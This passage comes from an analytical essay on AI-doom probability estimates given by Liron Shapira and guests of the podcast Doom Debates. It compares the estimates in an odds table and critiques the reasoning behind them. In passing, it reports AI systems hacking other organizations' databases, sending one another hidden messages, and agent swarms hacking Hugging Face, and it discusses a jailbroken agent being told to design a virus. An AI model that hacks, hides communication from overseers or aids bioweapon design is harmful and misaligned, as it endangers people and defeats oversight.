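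Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, objected more narrowly in a 2024 blog post that these probabilities are "too unreliable to inform policy". Shapira replied in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), dismissing the post as "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology".

That answers the charge that a subjective probability is meaningless, but not the charge that it is unreliable. Pope at 4 percent and Shapira at 50 could both be following Bayes' rule, and a government would still have to choose between them. Shapira could have given a better reply based on what he told Jaffee, which was that he doesn't want to argue about 10 versus 50 and that people who say 10 percent are not making a big methodological mistake. If a 10 percent risk is enough to justify stopping AI development, the policy does not depend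 on whether the true figure is 10 or 50. This reply fails with anyone who thinks the risk is far below 10 percent, and for them the dispute is still entirely about whether the estimates are reliable.

Lohn (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but says policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities and can describe uncertainty in other ways. Shapira's account of his own life gives this some support, because the choices he describes would make about as much sense with an estimate of 30 percent as with 50. He told Clarke that he would have children on the same schedule whether or not the world might end, and that he is more comfortable spending money early but still saves for retirement.

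### Forecasts with nearer deadlines

One way to judge a forecaster is to check past predictions. Shapira's best-documented miss is in the chapter list for the July 2025 crossover episode, which includes "Liron's failed unemployment forecast". The list doesn't give the unemployment rate he predicted or the deadline, so it doesn't show how far off he was. He has not given up on the idea that AI will take people's jobs. In March 2026 he published an interview with the journalist Robert Wright titled *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job*.

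He also claims some successes. He told Jaffee that, near the peak of the cryptocurrency boom, he had argued that blockchains had no real use beyond cryptocurrency itself. He said that this part of the industry later shrank by 99 percent. A segment of his May 2026 livestream, *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (Shapira, 2026), is titled "Google: The Big Rally I Called". He chose these examples afterwards. Testing whether his probabilities are reliable would take dozens of predictions, each with a number and a deadline fixed in advance.

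Other remarks were too vague to score as predictions. In 2023 he told Jaffee that GPT-4 was not yet dangerous because nobody could ask it for a program that would set up a website and earn money unaided. He said "maybe GPT-5 will be", but he also allowed for a middle period in which an AI earned a little money, as an amateur might. By 2026, the example he gave Clarke was an AI earning a billion dollars without help. The two remarks are compatible, but he never said how much money an AI would have to earn before its failure to foom counted against him.

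Even a precise and successful forecast may not help test Shapira's estimate. Pope predicted in 2023 that within five years there would be an AI like the best programmer in every language at once, working quickly and cheaply. Less than three years later, Shapira described the surreal experience of running five conversations with Claude Code at the same time. Pope's forecast was doing well, and he had made it while putting doom at 4 percent. Both men expected rapid progress in coding, so it cannot show which of them is right about doom.

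Shapira's doubts about superforecasters make it even harder for him to cite his own record as evidence. Their records are much better documented than his, yet he thinks their methods may fail on a question as unusual as AI doom. If so, being right about blockchains or Google shares is no reason to trust his estimate of AI doom.

His forecasts about AI disaster bear on it more directly, but they will provide only limited evidence. Shapira saw a 10 percent chance of disaster in the next year or two. If none occurs, the result will only slightly favour someone who had put the chance at zero, since Shapira also thought a safe outcome 90 percent likely. Safe passage through the early 2030s would be stronger evidence, because Shapira gives humanity a 60 percent chance of it, while Pope's estimate implies at least 96 percent. Someone who initially thought the two men equally likely to be right should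 then be about 62 percent in favour of Pope.

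## How guests' estimates compare

Guests on *Doom Debates* have put P(doom) from about one in ten thousand to near certainty. The table below lists fifteen of them. Most entries come from transcripts or episode notes. Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* (2026) collects the notes up to June 2026, and Doom Debates (2026) gives those for August and September.

The figures for Dean Ball, Vitalik Buterin and a former Anthropic employee are less certain, because Shapira quoted them from memory when he spoke to Peter Clarke. He hedged the first two with "I think". Ball's figure may also be out of date, because a September 2026 episode of Doom Debates has a segment titled "Former Trump adviser Dean Ball comes clean".

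The odds column compares each guest with Shapira's even odds. A dash marks a detail that the guest or the notes left out.

| Guest | Date | P(doom) | Odds of doom against Shapira's | What it covers | Main reason, or theme of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball, former White House adviser | Nov 2025 | About 0.01% | 10,000 times lower | – | Argued against banning superintelligence |
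| Robin Hanson, economist | July 2024 | Under 1% | At least 99 times lower | – | Past economic growth |
| Michael Timothy Bennett, AI researcher | Dec 2025 | "Tiny" | – | – | Scarce resources push superintelligence towards cooperation |
| Matthew Adelstein, philosophy blogger | Feb 2026 | 2.6% | 37 times lower | Misaligned AI only | Several ways of avoiding doom would all have to fail |
| Destiny, political streamer | Feb 2026 | 5%, up from under 1% | 19 times lower | Next 20 years | Has seen no alarming event yet |
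| Noah Smith, economist | March 2026 | About 10% | 9 times lower | Extinction or collapse of civilization | Someone uses AI agents to make a virus |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | By April 2026 | About 12% | 7 times lower | – | Speeding up defensive technology |
| Liam Robins, student | Aug 2026 | 17.42%, up from 3% and 8% in 2025 | 5 times lower | By 2050 | Own estimate of 42%, cut because superforecasters are calmer |
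| Michael Vassar, former head of the Singularity Institute | Aug 2026 | "Tens of percents" | – | By 2050 | Opposes the campaign to pause AI |
| Adam Khoja, Center for AI Safety | Sept 2026 | 40% | 1.5 times lower | – | AIs may betray the US and China alike |
| Emad Mostaque, former head of Stability AI | April 2026 | 50% | Equal | – | Too little time left to prepare |
| Richard Ren, Center for AI Safety | Sept 2026 | 50–65% | Up to 1.9 times higher | – | Experiments on current models |
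| Former Anthropic employee | By June 2026 | 85% | 6 times higher | – | – |
| Michael Ellsberg, writer | Nov 2025 | 99% | 99 times higher | – | The AI race resembles the nuclear arms race |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 2024 | 99.999% | 100,000 times higher | – | Nobody can control a superintelligence |

### Why odds compare them better

Percentage points are misleading near the ends of the scale. Buterin's 12 percent is 38 points from Shapira's 50 percent and about 12 points from Ball's 0.01 percent, which makes Buterin look much closer to Ball. In odds, Shapira's estimate is about 7 times Buterin's, while Buterin's is more than 1,300 times Ball's.

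Odds measure disagreement better than percentages because Bayes' rule multiplies odds to update a belief. One piece of evidence seven times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one would move Buterin to roughly 50 percent. Ball would need nearly five independent pieces of evidence that strong, and Yampolskiy nearly six that favor a safe world just as strongly.

Odds can exaggerate the gap between numbers that people choose loosely. One guest's 0.01 percent and another's 0.1 percent are a factor of ten apart, even if both guests only meant "very small". Odds are also less useful than probabilities for making decisions, because expected harm is proportional to probability. Going from 99 to 99.999 percent multiplies the odds by about a thousand but should change almost nobody's plans, while going from 5 to 50 percent makes the expected harm ten times as large.

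Shapira told Destiny that policy should be much the same whether the chance of doom is 20 or 80 percent, but that at 5 percent he has some sympathy for pressing ahead, because the benefits of AI could be so large. So a guest can be inside his "sane zone" and still reasonably oppose the pause he wants. Shapira told Robins in 2025 that the zone normally runs from 10 to 90 percent, then allowed a margin of error so that Robins's 8 percent would count.

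### Hanson's case from past growth

Shapira described his July 2024 debate with Hanson as picking up where Hanson and Yudkowsky had left off in 2008. Yudkowsky thought then that a single AI project might "foom", or rapidly improve itself, and overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought history made this very unlikely.

Hanson has long divided economic history into eras of fairly steady growth. By his rough figures, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. Farming made growth nearly 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. If AI brought a third jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

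That would be an astonishing change, but Hanson expects the whole economy to speed up together. In his view, progress comes from many small innovations that firms copy, buy and build on, so no single project gets far ahead of the others. AIs would be workers and owners in a crowded economy, and would need laws and contracts to deal with one another. One topic of the 2024 debate was whether they would respect those laws when dealing with humans.

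The two men also disagree about why humans dominate other animals. Hanson mostly credits culture, the knowledge that people accumulate and pass on over generations. If he is right, a machine with a better brain would not automatically gain the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over apes, because it would depend on the same shared knowledge as everyone else. Shapira credits the brain's ability to steer outcomes, which a machine could have on its own.

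Hanson's trend is a good reason to doubt that one basement project will take over the world, but a weaker reason to put the chance of doom below 1 percent. The trend rests on only two earlier jumps in growth, and neither involved a new kind of mind that could do without human workers. Growth across a whole economy also doesn't guarantee that everyone in it will do well, since farmers displaced many foragers. To stay under 1 percent, Hanson needs to be very confident both that the pattern will hold and that people won't be displaced in an economy that doubles every few months.

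The gap may be partly due to different definitions of doom. Hanson has argued that much of the fear of AI is fear of how strange any distant future would seem. Someone who thinks that way may not count a future run by artificial minds as doom, but Shapira would count it as doom if nearly everything he values had been lost.

### Similar numbers, different reasons

Khoja's 40 percent is very close to Shapira's 50. Evidence one and a half times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one would be enough to move someone from 40 percent to 50. Khoja led the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He and Shapira disagree about how anyone can learn whether AI is safe. According to Doom Debates, their September 2026 episode covered whether Yudkowsky's theoretical work on alignment had been a dead end. Shapira defended theory,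 specifically his "intellidynamics", while Khoja favoured experiments and the work of the AI companies.

This disagreement affects how each man should respond to new results. If several more generations of AI behave well in harder and harder tests, someone who learns mainly from experiments should become noticeably more hopeful. Shapira has much less reason to change his estimate, because he expects a sharp break between today's models and later ones. Two people whose estimates start ten points apart could therefore end up very far apart after reading the same papers.

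Khoja also argues that the United States and China could already slow AI down together by placing auditors inside each other's laboratories, much as American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under nuclear arms control. An AI project may be easier to hide than a missile, a difficulty also discussed in the episode. But if Khoja is right, much of his 40 percent estimate depends on whether governments act.

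Ren's estimate of 50 to 65 percent includes Shapira's. The same argument about method came up a week later, over a paper Ren had co-written. It reported that AI models have a measurable "functional wellbeing", meaning they act happy when they succeed at a task and sad when a user berates them. Ren avoids saying they are conscious. The paper builds on earlier work at the Center for AI Safety that found coherent preferences in AI models. Shapira counted the results as a victory for Yudkowsky, whose theory he says "called it twenty years ago", while Ren prefers to interpret the data without starting from a theory.

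Shapira's claim is hard to assess without a specific prediction to compare with the result. If Yudkowsky's theory implied that capable AIs would develop coherent preferences, finding such preferences supports the theory. The finding would support it much less if the theory fitted equally well with models that had no stable preferences. Even a successful prediction about preferences would not show whether those preferences will be dangerous.

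Mostaque's estimate is also 50 percent, but his plan differs from Shapira's. He says people have less than 1,000 days to get their act together, according to the episode notes in Shapira's *Doom Debates!*. He has founded a company, Intelligent Internet, that is meant to act as a counterweight to dangerous AI, whereas Shapira wants governments to be able to stop AI development.

A high estimate does not always go with support for a pause. Vassar puts the chance of doom by 2050 in the tens of percents, yet he calls the people trying to pause AI "bad people". Adelstein, whose estimate is 2.6 percent, agreed with Shapira that a global pause might be necessary.

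Shapira treats disagreement among sceptics as a weakness. He told Robins that the arguments of non-doomers on his show, such as Hanson, the economist Scott Sumner and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, "don't even line up". Robins agreed that he would trust superforecasters less if they were similarly divided. But the guests with high estimates disagree among themselves too, and sceptics can disagree with one another and still be right that the risk is low. If Bennett is correct that superintelligence will tend to cooperate, it doesn't matter whether Hanson is correct about growth.

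### Liam Robins

Robins came on the show in July 2025 with an estimate of 3 percent. He had combined his probabilities for the stops on the Doom Train to get about 38 percent, but he didn't trust that figure, so he multiplied it by a factor for each of three reasons. Earlier predictions of doom had failed (0.75), superforecasters thought humanity would be fine (0.2), and people with inside knowledge of AI did not seem alarmed (0.6).

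In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, the transcript of his conversation with Robins, Shapira concentrated on Robins's multipliers. He pointed out that people in a world about to end in 2027 would also have an unbroken record of survival, so they couldn't use that record to tell which world they were in. He mentioned a group of forecasters who had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32 percent, and he said that many of the low forecasts were made before ChatGPT. He also read out praise from former US security officials for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Robins raised his multipliers to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which took his estimate to 8 percent.

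The change in Robins's odds came from the debate, though Shapira overstated its size. He compared it to a jump from 50 percent to more than 90 percent. Robins's odds rose by a factor of about 2.8, which would take someone from 50 percent to 74 percent.

Robins called his multipliers Bayes factors but applied them to the probability, when Bayes' rule applies them to the odds. Used correctly, the same multipliers would have given him about 5 percent before the debate and 12 percent after it. He also said Shapira could plausibly argue him down from 30 percent to 15 or 20 percent on whether intelligence leads to moral goodness. The 8 percent doesn't seem to include that concession, which would have raised it a little further.

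By August 2026 Robins had reached 17.42 percent. He had stopped discounting for failed prophecies and for the calm of insiders, and he now took a weighted average of his own estimate, 42.22 percent, and the superforecasters' median of 0.88 percent by 2050:

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42

He had raised his own estimate, citing AI systems that hacked into other organizations' databases and sent one another hidden messages while admitting that this was wrong. But he had become more hopeful that people might stop a dangerous AI in time, because the incidents had served as warnings and governments and companies had reacted.

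Most of the increase, however, came from the new method. If Robins's own estimate had stayed at the previous year's 37.5 percent, the same average would have produced 15.5 percent. Shapira had objected to both of the discounts that Robins dropped, so the debate may have had a delayed effect. But people inside AI companies had also begun to warn of the danger much more openly, which gave Robins a separate reason to drop one of the discounts.

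The superforecasters' figure in the average, 0.88 percent, is their estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, which is much less severe than doom. Their figure for doom itself should be lower, but correcting it would hardly change the average, because the 0.88 contributes only about half a point.

### Noah Smith and Destiny

Smith's estimate rose about tenfold between his two appearances. He had put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent, and later said he might have put the chance of civilization collapsing at 1 percent. In Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, from March 2026, he gave about 10 percent for either.

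Smith changed his mind after seeing what AI agents can do, and the debate had little to do with it. Agents carry out long tasks for whoever gives the orders, and his main fear is that an angry teenager will tell a jailbroken one to design a virus and have a laboratory print it. Shapira worries most about a superintelligence killing people, which Smith still thinks it would have almost no reason to do. Smith said concentrating on Yudkowsky's scenario had distracted him from the danger of people misusing agents.

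Smith's 10 percent estimate is not very firm. He questioned several AI models, whose estimates started at 1.5 percent, and kept raising considerations until the estimates reached 10 percent and stopped rising. Chatbots often give way to persistent users, so their answers are weak evidence about the risk. He also cited a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and 10 percent, and he thought it wise to act as if the 10 percent group were right.

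Smith's figure also covers more outcomes than Shapira's. He expects some people would survive, and he declined to give a number when Shapira suggested 5 percent for a collapse with no recovery. His estimate under Shapira's definition is therefore probably below 10 percent.

Within one conversation, Destiny went from less than 1 percent for human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years to 5 percent for AI doom in the next twenty. The shorter period makes the increase larger than it looks. Spread evenly, 1 percent over a century is about 0.01 percent a year, while 5 percent over twenty years is about 0.26 percent a year. But the second estimate was for doom, which is broader than extinction.

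Destiny learned arguments during the debate but no new facts about what AI had done, and he stayed at 5 percent because he had not yet seen an alarming event. He had earlier guessed that there was a 15 to 25 percent chance of a major warning within five to ten years, and that people would then have a 90 percent chance of getting AI under control. Those guesses imply only a 1.5 to 2.5 percent chance that such a warning comes and people still fail to control AI. The rest of his 5 percent must come from disasters without a warning or from later years, unless he just chose a round number.

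Destiny said that a hacking event or a physically destructive one would raise his estimate by 20 or 30 points almost at once. In August 2026, Shapira devoted an episode to OpenAI's account of how swarms of AI agents had exploited unknown security flaws to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Destiny counts this hack, by his own rule his estimate would be 25 to 35 percent.

Smith's and Shapira's estimates were only five points apart, but the same news could move them in opposite directions. Smith told Shapira that agents going off track lower his P(doom), because an agent that doesn't reliably obey is less useful to a murderer and because society gets a warning from small accidents before a large one.

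### How far the sample can be trusted

The guests show that people who have thought about AI doom and are willing to argue about it in public still give vastly different estimates, and they show where the disagreements lie. They can't show how common each view is, because Shapira chooses whom to invite and the guests choose whether to come. People who find the subject silly have little reason to spend two hours discussing it, so they are less likely to appear.

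The available numbers also cover only some of the show's guests. Play Podcasts lists 167 episodes, and most of the episode notes give no figure for the guest. A host has more reason to advertise an estimate of 2.6 or 99 percent than one of 15 percent, so the table probably contains too many extremes. Its median is Robins's 17 percent, but adding two more sceptics would lower it to Buterin's 12 percent.

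Shapira himself may push guests' estimates upwards. Guests usually know that he says 50 percent, and people's guesses tend to drift towards a number they have just heard. He cheered when Destiny said 5 percent and told him that 2 percent would have been "an insane bet". He also publicizes guests' shifts towards his view. In December 2025 he announced that his argument had "swayed" Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, though the notes don't give Levitt's estimate before or after. None of the notes from November 2025 to June 2026 advertises a guest who lowered their estimate.

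A much larger sample of AI researchers gave lower estimates. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Shapira told Robins that surveys of people in the AI industry seem to show a median above 10 percent, higher than this survey found. Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply, so its sample is partly self-selected too. The survey also predates the AI agents that changed Smith's mind.
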